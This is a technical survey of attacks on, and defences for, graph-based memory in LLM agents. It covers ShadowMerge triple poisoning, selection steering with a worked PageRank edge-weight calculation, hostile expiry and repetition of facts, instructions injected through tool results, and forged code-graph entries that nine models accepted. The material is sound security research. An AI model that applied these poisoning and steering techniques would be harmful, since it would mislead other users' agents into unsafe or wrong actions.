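Graphiti also had a harder task in the comparison. For Mem0 with original text, the test software found the old entry, deleted it and added the new one. For Graphiti, the software only added the new episode and relied on Graphiti to detect what had changed. The scores therefore don't show how often Graphiti records a change correctly. The score of 1 in 40 for two-part sentences is even weaker evidence about how it handles outdated facts, since Yang describes that category as a test of whether a system can edit part of an entry.

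Haghifam and colleagues' test is less sensitive to wording because a language model reads the retrieved facts and answers a question. On one set of synthetic medical histories, Graphiti scored 49.2 percent with GPT-5 as the reader, third among eight memory systems. The team's own system, STAM, scored highest at 52.9 percent. With a much smaller model as the reader, Graphiti scored 26.8 percent and STAM 37.4 percent. GPT-5 scored higher without any memory system, reaching 63.2 percent when it read as much of the patient's record as would fit.

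In the same study, STAM linked 53.9 percent of outdated facts to their replacements, up from 28.6 percent with simpler rules. It still missed almost half of the replacements, even though it was built for medical records.

### Changes that nobody states

A new statement can make an old fact false without explicitly contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict and gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant that still recommends cycling gear for the commute has missed the connection.

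The researchers distinguish changes to the same attribute from changes that spread to a different one. For example, setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland implies that the user no longer lives in Seattle, and both statements concern where the user lives. A broken leg, by contrast, changes the user's health, which affects the commute.

MemStrata's rule would miss the second kind of change. If the fitters report that they have put P7's old casing back, the new triple describes the casing, which is a different relation from maximum pressure, so the rule leaves the 9 bar limit in force. A truth maintenance system could catch this if someone had recorded the casing as a reason for the limit.

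STALE contains 400 such conflicts, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each has three questions:

- whether the old fact still holds
- a request that wrongly assumes it does
- an ordinary request that depends on the new situation without mentioning it

For the cyclist, these would be a question about whether the user still cycles to work, and requests for a bicycle maintenance plan and a commuting plan for the week. The best model answered 55.2 percent of all questions correctly. Models often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it, and they often accepted an outdated assumption in the question.

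STALE uses synthetic conversations from which the researchers removed other evidence about each change, so an agent in a factory might get more hints. But every conflict in STALE comes from an honest change. An attacker could exploit the same kind of inference without submitting a false limit, by reporting a stronger casing and letting the agent conclude that the limit has risen.

### Revoked facts that still reach the agent

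When a system marks a fact as revoked, the mark has to affect what the agent reads. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) reports that Zep ignores time during retrieval. Shen, Toyoda and Leung measured the consequences in five memory systems, including Graphiti, in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026).

They loaded each system with an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new policy that prohibited it. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. An agent then asked an ordinary question, received up to ten facts and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each of nine language models was tested on each scenario ten times, giving 810 trials for each system and defence.

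In the main test, Shen and colleagues wrote the old policy into Graphiti already marked as revoked. Graphiti returned it in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above the current policy every time. The researchers attribute the ranking to the old policies' wording, which tended to be more absolute and which the search favoured. The agents took the unsafe action in 44.2 percent of trials.

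| Defence on Graphiti | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| Tell the model to disregard superseded facts | 38.4% |
| Check the chosen action against current policy | 19.0% |
| Return only facts not marked as revoked | 0% |

Telling the models to ignore old facts helped little because they received only the text of each fact, without its dates, and couldn't tell which facts were old. Zep documents a ready-made context block that developers can use to include the dates beside each fact. The dates might have helped the models, but keeping revoked facts out of the results is simpler and eliminated the unsafe actions in this experiment.

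Mem0 leaves out expired facts by default, and with that setting no agent took an unsafe action. When the researchers changed the setting to return expired facts, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 42.1 percent on the same data.

The models' susceptibility ranged from 15 to 60 percent, with no clear relation to their general capability. The agents' instructions made a larger difference. Agents took the unsafe action 81 percent of the time in the four scenarios where their instructions did not prohibit it, and 12.9 percent of the time in the five where they did. The two groups used different scenarios, so the prohibition may not explain the whole gap.

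The 44.2 percent result also doesn't estimate everyday use. In a second test, the researchers gave Graphiti plain text stating that one policy replaced another and let it update the graph itself. The agents then took the unsafe action in 10 percent of trials. However, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in only four of the nine scenarios, and a filter that relies on this mark can't work in the other five. The systems Mem0, langmem and cognee recorded no revocations in this test. Zep recorded six but did not show the marks to applications. The test used Zep's community edition, which Yang notes the company had retired in favour of Graphiti.

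Shen and colleagues also built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory. It withholds facts marked as revoked, then withholds the older fact wherever two of the remaining facts conflict. On Mem0 with plain text, it prevented all the unsafe actions, including a few that the ordinary filter had missed. On Graphiti with plain text, it made no useful difference, as there were 83 unsafe actions with the guard and 81 without it.

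When the memory supplied no dates, an early version of the guard used the order of the search results to guess which fact was older. It withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 percent. The final version keeps both facts when it can't date them. A false report with a later date would still mislead it.

### When the agent's own notes preserve the error

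Filtering out a revoked fact does not remove conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by saving each unsafe decision as a new memory, then giving another agent a related task.

Every time the decision was written directly into the graph, Graphiti kept it as a current fact. The filter still removed the revoked policy, but it left the decision in place because the decision was still marked as current. The next agent took the unsafe action in 71.6 percent of runs, and agents two tasks later did so in 83.1 percent. Without a saved decision, the same filter had reduced unsafe actions to zero.

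Graphiti's normal process for adding text limited the damage. It stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded, leaving 22 active. With the filter on, the next agent took the unsafe action in 7.5 percent of all these runs. A developer who logs every decision as a fact would get results closer to those of the direct test.

Having another agent check the decision gave little protection. In another experiment, a reviewer queried the same graph with its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3 percent of runs. The rate fell to 81.7 percent when the first agent saved no record of its decision, so most of the agreement came from both agents reading the same revoked policy. Filtering every agent's reads from the start prevented all the unsafe actions.

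### Tracing a summary back to a poisoned source

To find conclusions that rest on a false fact, a system must record what each memory came from. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that keeps this record and uses it to control what agents may read and do. Its graph links agents, sources, memories and actions to show how information moved between them. Unlike Graphiti, it does not look for contradictions.

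Suppose one agent reads a forum post that gives P7's maximum as 9 bar and saves the claim. Another agent summarises that memory as "the P7 model range takes 9 bar". The summary doesn't mention the forum, but MAP-Graph can follow recorded links from the summary to the first memory and then to the post. If the post is labelled as poisoned, the system lowers its trust in the summary too.

It calculates the trust in a memory as a product, limited to values between 0 and 1:

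trust = S × I × F × P × V × A

S is the lowest trust level among the original sources. I is a penalty for ancestors that carry a warning label, and F is a penalty for each time an agent rewrote the information. P is 1 if the current agent has permission to read the memory and 0 otherwise. V is a small bonus for highly trusted ancestors, and A is the reliability of the agent that wrote the memory.

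If the summary has S = 0.8, F = 0.87, P = 1, V = 1 and A = 0.95, its trust is about 0.66 without a warning label (I = 1). A poisoned ancestor lowers I to 0.25 and the trust to about 0.17. MAP-Graph multiplies the trust by the summary's similarity to the question, so the summary also ranks lower in the search results.

MAP-Graph runs a second check when an agent proposes an action. The best supporting memory needs a trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. If any memory supporting a high-risk action has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor, MAP-Graph blocks the action. An agent therefore could not use the summary to set P7 to 8 bar if the factory classed that as high-risk.

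Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 synthetic tasks, each with four agents. In 450 of them, a poisoned source influenced later memories. The table shows how often the agents then took a prohibited action in those tasks.

| Memory system | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Shared memory without provenance | 30.9% |
| Labels on each memory, but no tracing of ancestors | 36.4% |
| Tracing of ancestors before high-risk actions only | 22.2% |
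| MAP-Graph | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the check on actions | 34.9% |

Labels alone didn't help because a summary has no label of its own. Tracing also helped little without the check on actions, since agents still acted on memories that MAP-Graph had ranked lower. The system allowed 90.2 percent of the harmless tasks, slightly more than any of the seven alternatives, so it did not achieve its result by refusing everything. Its reported success rate of 95 percent is generous, because any refusal, redaction or request for checking counts as a success when the action should not go ahead. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 72.7 percent of tasks.

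The benchmark also supplied labels identifying the poisoned sources, so the experiment shows what a system can do after someone has discovered that a source is false. Until then, the system would accept the forged work order for P7. Each method ran once, on templated tasks, and the memory was reset for every task. A graph that an agent maintains for months would have much longer chains of ancestors.

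Longer chains matter because a memory written from an agent's message is linked to everything the agent had retrieved, even what the agent didn't use. Distrust could therefore spread through a long-running graph as it does under strict taint tracking, but more slowly, because MAP-Graph returns at most five memories at a time.

### What a complete removal has to cover

MAP-Graph keeps tainted memories for audit and restricts their use. An operator who wants the false maximum for P7 to have no further influence has more places to check:

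| Where the error can remain | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| The 9 bar statement | Delete it, or exclude it from every search about the present |
| The forged work order | Mark it as false so that nobody extracts the statement again |
| Derived facts, such as "P7 may run at 8 bar" | Withdraw them, or derive them again without the false premise |
| Decisions and notes that agents saved | Trace them and treat them as derived facts |
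| Copies in other graphs, caches and reports | Find the recipients and correct each copy |
| Summaries that mention 9 bar | Write them again from the remaining facts |
| Search indexes and learned embeddings | Remove the old entries, and retrain any embedding that used them |
| The true 6 bar statement | Restore it, because the false report gave it an end date |

Zep tells developers to delete a fact by deleting its edge, which removes the statement itself. The last row is easy to overlook. If the operator removes 9 bar but leaves 6 bar expired, the graph has no current limit for P7. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), when the graph invalidates a fact, it also stores which episodes were responsible. The operator can use this record to search for every fact that the forged work order retired, including facts about other pumps.

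If the records of derivation are incomplete, the operator can rebuild the graph from its stored episodes, leaving out the forged one and any in which agents recorded conclusions based on it. This takes much more work than deleting an edge. Even a clean rebuild cannot undo anything the plant did while the 9 bar limit was in force.

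## Hostile writers in shared agent memory: ShadowMerge and selection steering

To make the forged work order for P7 convincing, an attacker needed the fitters' account. A graph that many people share is easier to attack, because attackers can write to it from their own accounts. Suppose the factory's operators, fitters and contractors each talk to an assistant, and all the assistants store what they learn in one graph. A contractor's message on Monday can then change the answer an operator gets on Friday. The contractor could add a false value beside the true one, or leave every record alone and change which records the operator's agent reads.

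### A second value beside the true one

Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, studied the first possibility. Write the true triple as (a, r, v) and the false one as (a, r′, v′). The two conflict in their sense if

- both are about the same entity, a
- the system treats the relations r and r′ as equivalent, or retrieves them together
- the values v and v′ disagree

For example, (P7, rated pressure, 9 bar) conflicts with (P7, maximum pressure, 6 bar) if the system merges the two names for the relation. A question about P7's limit can then retrieve both triples, and the language model has to choose between them. According to Luo and colleagues, current graph memories accept such pairs without resolving the conflict, so the false value can cause harm without replacing the true one.

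The attacker in the study is an ordinary user who sends one message and cannot see or edit the graph. For the attacker's false claim to reach another user's agent, the system must extract it as a triple, merge it with the right entity and relation, and retrieve it for a later question.

The chance of getting through is therefore a product:

P(extracted and merged) × P(retrieved, given that it was extracted and merged)

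If each factor is 0.7, the claim reaches the agent only 49 percent of the time. This is why attacks designed for text memories often fail against graphs. A text memory can store a false sentence verbatim and retrieve it by its wording, whereas a graph keeps only what the extraction step produces from the sentence. Luo and colleagues' attack accounts for all three stages. It assumes that the attacker can guess which entity a future question will mention and can find the true answer, for instance in a public catalogue or manual.

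### How often the false value won

Mem0 can store memories as a graph as well as text, using a language model to extract entities and relations from each conversation. Luo and colleagues attached this graph memory to three test assistants, which answered medical questions, recommended products and carried out tasks with tools such as email and banking software. They chose 113 target entities. For each one, they fed the memory 20 unrelated interactions, one honest interaction about the entity and then the attacker's message. Other users then asked five questions related to each entity, 565 in all.

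The team compared ShadowMerge with a plain false statement and with two older attacks, MINJA and GragPoison, adapted to the same conditions. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Medicine | Shopping | Tool use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0% | 29.3% |
| GragPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
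| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

GragPoison's low scores here are consistent with its success against GraphRAG, where it could add whole documents to the collection instead of having to work through a few ordinary messages. ShadowMerge only slightly reduced accuracy on unrelated questions, from 98.4 percent without an attack to 97.3 percent.

ShadowMerge's false triple passed extraction and merging in 95.8 percent of cases, and the selector returned it in 94.8 percent. The attack succeeded in 93.8 percent, so the agent nearly always followed the triple once it had read it. The triple usually came first in the search results, which may have helped persuade the agent. GragPoison's main obstacle was retrieval, with a retrieval rate of 57.9 percent.

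However, the test gave each entity only one honest interaction, and the attacker's message came after it. Doubling the background interactions from 20 to 40 left the attack's success rate at 90 percent, but those interactions concerned other entities. A graph that held a datasheet and a hundred inspection records for P7 might resist the attack better.

In a small test on ten of the tool-use entities, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of questions against Graphiti and 92 percent against Mem0. Graphiti extracted the false triple every time but merged it with the right entity in only 80 percent of cases. Each entity accounts for ten percentage points, so the gap between the two systems could easily be due to chance.

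### Why rewording the message did not help

Luo and colleagues tested one defence, in which a language model rephrases the attacker's message before the memory stores it. On a sample of ten entities from each area, the attack's average success rate was 91.3 percent both with and without rephrasing. With rephrasing, the rate fell by 10 points for shopping and rose by 2 for medicine and 8 for tool use. A faithful paraphrase keeps the entity, the relation and the false value, which are all the graph extracts. For example, "P7 is rated for 9 bar" and "the rating of pump P7 is 9 bar" produce the same triple.

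The researchers suggest defences that examine relations instead of wording. A system could record who wrote each relation, check whether that writer has authority over it, resolve conflicts before storage, or hide disputed values from other users. They tested none of these and note that false alarms and delays would need separate study.

In the pump example, a limit of one maximum pressure per pump would expose the conflict between 6 and 9 bar but not show which is correct. A rule that only engineers may set the maximum would stop the contractor, but it would also stop one who had noticed a real mistake, unless the system forwarded the claim to an engineer. Free-form relations are harder to check. In one of Luo and colleagues' medical examples, the false relation is that nitric oxide is "not crucial" to a drug's effect, so a schema would need a rule that this contradicts "crucial".

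### Moving a true record into view

ShadowMerge leaves a false triple in the graph, and a system that records provenance can trace the triple to its writer. In *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) describe a different attack, which they call selection steering. The attacker changes the connections in the graph so that the selector picks different records, but every record that reaches the agent is authentic.

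A trust cap based on provenance cannot stop the attack, because each selected record comes from a trusted source. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must transfer money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shares the memory adds six edges, which move an unrelated but trusted passage to the top of the results, and the first agent then pays the wrong author.

The attack depends on how the selector scores records. HippoRAG 2 uses Personalized PageRank, which imagines a walker moving at random through the graph. The walker starts at an entity named in the question, called a seed. At each step it either jumps back to a seed, with probability α, or follows an edge, choosing heavier edges more often. A record's score is the share of time the walker spends there. In symbols, the scores π satisfy

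π = αr + (1 − α)Pᵀπ

where r gives the chance of starting at each point and P gives the chances of moving from one point to another. Fei and colleagues used α = 0.5 and passed the five highest-scoring records to the agent.

A new edge at a seed creates no additional walking time. It diverts some of the time that the walker already spends at the seed. If a writer adds an edge of weight W from a seed to some record, the record's score rises by about

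(1 − α) × π(seed) × W / (W + S)

where S is the total weight of the seed's existing edges. The flip condition compares this gain with the gap between the record and the lowest-scoring record that the selector picked. If the gain is larger, the new record takes that place. A fuller version also subtracts what the seed's old neighbours lose.

Suppose an operator asks whether P7 may run at 8 bar. P7 is the seed. Its score is 0.6, and its existing edges have a total weight of 9. The datasheet scores 0.045 and is the fifth and last record selected. An authentic inspection report for another pump, P9, is left out because it scores 0.010, which is 0.035 below the datasheet.

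| Weight of a new edge from P7 to P9's report | Gain in score | Does the report displace the datasheet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.030 | no |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 2/11 = 0.055 | yes |

With the heavier edge, the agent receives a true figure for the wrong pump and no longer sees the datasheet for P7. The gain cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, however heavy the edge is, so this attacker could not close a larger gap. Before the attack, an operator knows every term in the formula except W and can therefore calculate which questions are at risk.

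### Predicting the flips, and the harm they do

Fei and colleagues tested the formula by recording its predictions for 732 questions before attacking a new graph. The predictions ranked the questions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The actual share of changed selections was higher than predicted, by at most 5.3 percentage points. The formula underestimates the share because it ignores that the walker can return to the new record along the added edge.

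A changed selection often does no harm. In one real case, the wrong record needed a gain of 0.00076 to reach fifth place. Five added edges supplied 0.00079, and it took fifth as predicted, but the correct record stayed first. On a larger graph, the attack misdirected 22 of the 499 money transfers that the agent would otherwise have made correctly. In the shared memory from the two-author example, it misdirected 14 of 132.

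The researchers also tested a writer who could add only text and relied on HippoRAG 2 to turn it into edges. On 36.5 percent of 200 questions, the added text changed which records were selected without any of the writer's own passages being selected. Only 8 of 140 correct answers became wrong, so most of the displaced records were evidently not the ones the agent needed.

### The own-records rule

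As a simple defence, Fei and colleagues propose that a selector searching for one user should ignore any edge someone else wrote, unless the edge touches one of that writer's own records. In the operator's search, the selector would ignore the contractor's edge from P7 to P9's inspection report, because the contractor didn't write the report. An edge from P7 to the contractor's own repair note would still count, so the operator could find the note.

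For PageRank, the rule needs two additions. A record that matches the wording of the question normally gains score and passes some of it to its neighbours, but under the rule another writer's record does not pass on that gain. The rule also prevents another writer from weakening a seed by adding many passages that name it. Without these additions, the writer who used only text could still change many selections.

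The researchers prove a limit on what a hostile writer can do to the walk. Let A be the writer's own records that touch the edges they added or changed, and let ω and ω′ be the scores before and after, leaving out walks that start at the writer's records. If the starting weights are unchanged, the total change in the scores of everyone else's records is at most

(2/α) × (ω(A) + ω′(A))

With α = 0.5, a writer whose records hold 1 percent of the score before and after can shift at most 8 percent in total. If none of the writer's records are involved, the shift is zero.

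They tested the rule on long two-person conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, treating each speaker in turn as the attacker. More than half of the 694 questions needed something the attacker had said, so blocking the attacker completely removed information needed for the answers. The first column below gives the average share of relevant records that the selector found without an attack. The second gives the share of questions for which it found at least one correct record when added edges promoted a wrong one.

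| Defence | Relevant records found, no attack | Questions with a correct record, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Remove only the other speaker's connections | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Drop selected records within two steps of a suspicious edge | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

In a separate run, the rule kept a correct record on 58.8 percent of questions. Someone who knew exactly which edges to delete would have kept one on 59.1 percent.

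The fourth defence in the table, a provenance filter applied after selection, did much worse than no defence because it discards everything near the hostile edge. In the P7 example, that edge starts at P7 because the operator asked about P7, so the filter also discards the datasheet and the other records about P7. A narrower filter, which dropped only the records at the ends of suspicious edges, kept a correct record on 54.2 percent of questions but did nothing against edges that pointed to entities instead of records.

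The rule can reduce retrieval more when honest writers depend on one another's connections. When the researchers divided the source passages between two writers for two other sets of questions, the share of relevant records found fell by up to 3.2 percentage points.

### Expiring another writer's facts

Graphiti gives a fact an end date when a newer statement contradicts it, even if someone else made that statement. Fei and colleagues had one speaker contradict a fact that the other had stated. A single contradicting turn expired the fact in 158 of 187 attempts, while an unrelated remark expired no facts.

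The effect on answers depends on whether the application searches expired facts. When the search was limited to valid facts, the agent gave wrong answers to 64 percent of 66 questions it had previously got right, compared with 5 percent after an unrelated remark. This happened even though the researchers removed every fact the hostile speaker had supported. At the factory, a filter could hide the contractor's false claim about P7 in the same way, but the true limit of 6 bar would still have an end date, so the operator's agent would not find it.

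This attack complicates the remedy for outdated facts. Shen and colleagues eliminated unsafe actions in their main test by hiding everything marked as revoked. The same filter enables the attack, because wrongly expiring a fact hides it as effectively as deleting it. Showing expired facts to the agent would bring back the problem of outdated facts. A system therefore has to check that whoever expired a fact was entitled to do so before it hides the fact.

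Under the own-records rule, an expiry counts for a user only if that user or the fact's own writer caused it. With this rule and the same filter on the hostile speaker's facts, the agent lost only one answer. A-MemGuard, an existing defence that looks for inconsistent memories, prevented none of the 42 errors and spoiled 9 of the corresponding answers when there was no attack.

To apply the rule, Graphiti must identify whose statement expired each fact. Fei and colleagues found that Graphiti doesn't record this when it marks a fact invalid, so they had to infer it from the order of events. This conflicts with the talk cited earlier, which described a graph that stores the responsible episodes. An operator should check which is true of the installed version before relying on it for repairs.

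The rule also blocks honest corrections. If an operator recorded 9 bar for P7 by mistake and a fitter contradicted it with the correct 6 bar, the operator's fact would not expire in the operator's own searches. The rule lets users treat chosen writers as themselves, so the operator could include the fitters, but then anyone who took over a fitter's account could also expire the operator's facts in those searches.

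### Burying a fact under repetition

Graphiti can also rank facts by how many episodes mention them. If someone submits a fact that the graph already contains, Graphiti merges the copy with the original and adds one to the count. A hostile writer can therefore keep resubmitting some of a victim's true facts until another true fact drops out of the results.

Fei and colleagues had one speaker resubmit the other's own facts, typically five per question. The correct fact fell out of the top ten on 83 percent of questions. The agent got 70 percent of the 66 questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, although it read nothing new. Ordinary resubmissions caused errors on only 2 percent. When the researchers counted a mention only if the victim or the fact's writer had made it, the agent kept all but one of its correct answers.

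These percentages cover only the 162 of 430 questions for which ten resubmissions were enough to displace the fact, so they would be lower across all 430. The attack also requires the application to choose this ranking. Graphiti's default ranking, which combines two kinds of text search, did not change in any of 135 tests.

The selector determines whether this kind of attack is possible, and one system can offer both safe and unsafe selectors. Fei and colleagues classified ten selectors based on their code. A selector is exposed if added connections can raise a score without limit or push a fact out of the pool it chooses from.

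| System | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | PageRank | Text search, used when no entity matches |
| Graphiti | Ranking by mentions | Default ranking, and ranking by distance from the user |
| Mem0 | Graph search | Text search |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | Community summaries and local search | |
| LightRAG | | Local search |

All ten behaved as predicted in tests. In Mem0's graph search, for example, the weakness comes from a size limit. The search collects up to 100 relations attached to the entities in a question, then returns the five whose words best match the question. When a writer attached 100 or more new relations to an entity, the search failed to collect the correct relation for half of the questions.

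An exposed selector does not always lead to wrong answers. With GraphRAG's method of grouping entities, six added edges cut the share of questions for which the agent saw the right community from 84.5 to 51.3 percent. Answer accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but it was just 10.7 percent before the attack, so it had little room to fall.

### What the own-records rule does not cover

The rule does not check whether a record is true. If the contractor writes a report that P7's maximum is 9 bar, the edge from P7 to that report touches the contractor's own record, so it counts in full. The rule therefore gives no protection against ShadowMerge. After the text attack on HippoRAG 2, four answers were still wrong under the rule, and each time the agent had read one of the hostile writer's passages. The rule does make this influence traceable to a named writer, which gives a check on the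 selected records something to examine.

A writer can also displace other records by attaching many of their own to P7. The walker then keeps moving between P7 and the contractor's notes and reaches the datasheet less often. In the LoCoMo memory, a writer with unlimited records could make the selector lose the correct record on 9.7 percent of questions, usually with one of the writer's own records visible in the results. A writer who used up to 1,024 records and chose the best placement for each question could displace the correct record while keeping their own records out of the results on at most 9.5 percent of questions. Fei and colleagues prove that any filter that keeps a writer's records fully connected to the entities they mention has this weakness.

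The limit also applies to each writer separately, so someone who opens twenty accounts gets twenty allowances unless the system can tell that the accounts belong to one person. The proof covers only PageRank, and the evidence for mention counts and communities is experimental.

### Instructions hidden in tool results

A hostile writer doesn't need an account if the agent stores text from the emails, web pages and other tool results it reads. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an email that gives a false new address for a colleague. The agent stores the address and later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker. Across five agents, their attack got the false content into memory about 98 percent of the time, and it influenced later behaviour about 60 percent of the time. These averages don't isolate the effect of using a graph.

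Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of memory directly in *MemoryDojo*. They appended one malicious instruction to a tool result, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and checked whether it followed the instruction in later sessions. Of the five systems they tested, only Graphiti stored a graph of entities and relations. They used the variant of Mem0 that extracts facts as text. The results below are for instructions they had optimised against each system, in sequences of 3 to 35 related tasks.

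| Memory | Stored some form of the instruction | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Followed it, share of later tasks | Sequences with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti (graph) | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora (linked facts and episodes) | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
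| Letta (hierarchical memory) | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |

Graphiti always stored the instruction but seldom returned it. In one case the researchers inspected, the original episode contained the instruction word for word, but the facts that the search returned did not include it. The agent also completed 81 percent of its tasks with Graphiti, more than with any other system, so the lower attack rate was not due to the memory being generally useless. When Graphiti did return the instruction, the agent followed it about 30 percent of the time, about the same as with Mem0.

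The systems also return different amounts of text, which could explain part of the difference. Graphiti's advantage may not extend to false facts, because a fact such as "P7's maximum is 9 bar" fits into a triple more easily than an instruction such as "forward every invoice to this address". ShadowMerge's 80 percent success against Graphiti is some evidence for this, although that test was small.

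Longer histories weakened the attacks. After about 50 earlier conversations had filled the memory, agents using Graphiti followed an attacker's instruction in 1.5 percent of later tasks, but 12.9 percent of the sequences still contained at least one successful attack.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the MPBench benchmark. They don't describe either agent as using a graph, and they excluded memories shared by several users. OpenClaw stored the malicious content in 34 percent of cases and HERMES in 67 percent. Once stored, it influenced a later session 17 percent of the time in OpenClaw and 65 percent in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent against OpenClaw and 43 percent against HERMES.

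Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent uses its memory. HERMES stores more and places its memory in the model's input at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Both agents used the same language model, so the model doesn't explain the difference.

In MPBench, the attack most like a false pump pressure is a false statement presented as ordinary knowledge, with no command to remember it. OpenClaw stored 8 percent of these statements and HERMES stored 65 percent. Such statements are also harder to detect. The best of four existing filters detected 84 percent of attacks with explicit signs such as a command to save something, but only 43 percent of those that looked like ordinary content.

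There is evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory, but it does not show how often attackers target graphs. Dash and colleagues cite real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of AI memory for profit. Neither paper identifies a knowledge graph as the affected memory in any of these cases. The success rates for Mem0's graph, HippoRAG 2 and Graphiti come from test deployments.

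## Oracle Poisoning: false entries in a production code graph

An attacker who can write to the database can enter a false triple directly, whereas the attacker in the ShadowMerge study had to word a message so that a language model would turn it into the right triple. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tried this direct method on a working graph of about 42 million nodes, with its operator's permission. The graph describes a large body of software, including which functions call which and which packages a project depends on. AI agents query it to answer programmers' questions about the code.

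### Five conditions for the attack

The agents reach the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An agent sends an exact database query and receives the matching nodes and edges. No language model extracts facts from text along the way, so a false entry reaches the agent just as the attacker wrote it. The researchers consider a system potentially vulnerable if it meets five conditions:

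- Agents query a structured store of data.
- An attacker can write to the store, commonly because tools connect with shared credentials that give every user the same rights.
- Entries have no record of provenance.
- Agents treat query results as ground truth.
- Nothing checks the entries against the authoritative source, which here is the code itself.

In the tested graph, anyone with a valid MCP session could run commands that changed the database. On some cloud systems, programs on an employee's computer can obtain stored login tokens, so an outsider who gets a program onto that computer may gain the same access.

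The team added 19 false nodes to the production graph in five scenarios and deleted them afterwards. In one scenario, when asked for the latest version of a package, an agent recommended a fake version 99.0.1 from the attacker's address. In a sixth scenario, the attacker changes the record of an existing function. The team tested that attack outside the production graph to avoid altering existing production data.

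### An input check that did not exist

The most instructive scenario concerns SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text and the program runs them. Checking the input first helps prevent this. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added three invented functions to the graph, one to receive a user's request, one to check the input and one to query the database. They linked the functions in that order and labelled the check as compliant with the guidelines of OWASP, a software security organisation.

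An agent that asks the graph whether the path is safe can then reason as follows:

1. The first function passes the user's input to the check.
2. The check cleans the input in line with OWASP's guidelines.
3. The input reaches the database only after that.
4. SQL injection on this path is therefore mitigated.

The conclusion follows from the first three statements, but those statements are false, so it is a derived fact with false premises, like the permission to run pump P7 at 8 bar. A careful reviewer might still object to the second step, because labeling a check compliant doesn't show that it works.

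Before the attack, the agent found no record of the first function and correctly answered that it could not confirm any input check, treating the missing fact as unknown rather than false. But because the graph held no true entry for the false ones to contradict, a consistency check would not have caught them. A schema check would probably have passed the new nodes too, because they followed the graph's own conventions.

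In a follow-up test, the agent could also see records of the programmers' tasks, none of which mentioned the check. It kept its conclusion, reasoning that not all code changes appear in such records. That explanation is reasonable, so this weak evidence against the false entry did not help.

### What 269 out of 269 measures

The main experiment tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each. The researchers gave each model a tool for querying the graph and asked it to answer yes or no, with a brief justification, to whether SQL injection was mitigated in the function. The models accepted the false claim in 269 trials, and the remaining trial timed out.

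The tool returned the same three false records for every query, so the size of the graph did not matter. The team repeated the test with a real database that contained the false records and got consistent results. With 30 acceptances in 30 trials, a model's true acceptance rate could still be as low as 88 percent. The total includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that accepted the claim with caveats, which the raters had first classed as mixed. If those six are not counted as acceptances, the total is 263 of 269, or 98 percent.

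The result depended on how well the attacker imitated genuine entries:

| Appearance of the false entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name, such as "hack_sanitize_v2" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasonable name, but with a flaw such as the wrong file extension | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Correct naming and a reference to OWASP | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented code reviews and security tests as well | 100% | 100% | 100% |

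The main experiment used the third level, "competent." An attacker needs little skill to reach this level, since anyone who can query the graph can copy its naming conventions.

All nine models also accepted the fake package version in all 270 trials. When the graph presented obviously insecure code as an established pattern, three models accepted it in only 0 to 20 percent of trials. They recognised the code as bad practice, but judging an entry's content rather than its source would not help with a plausible falsehood such as 9 bar for P7.

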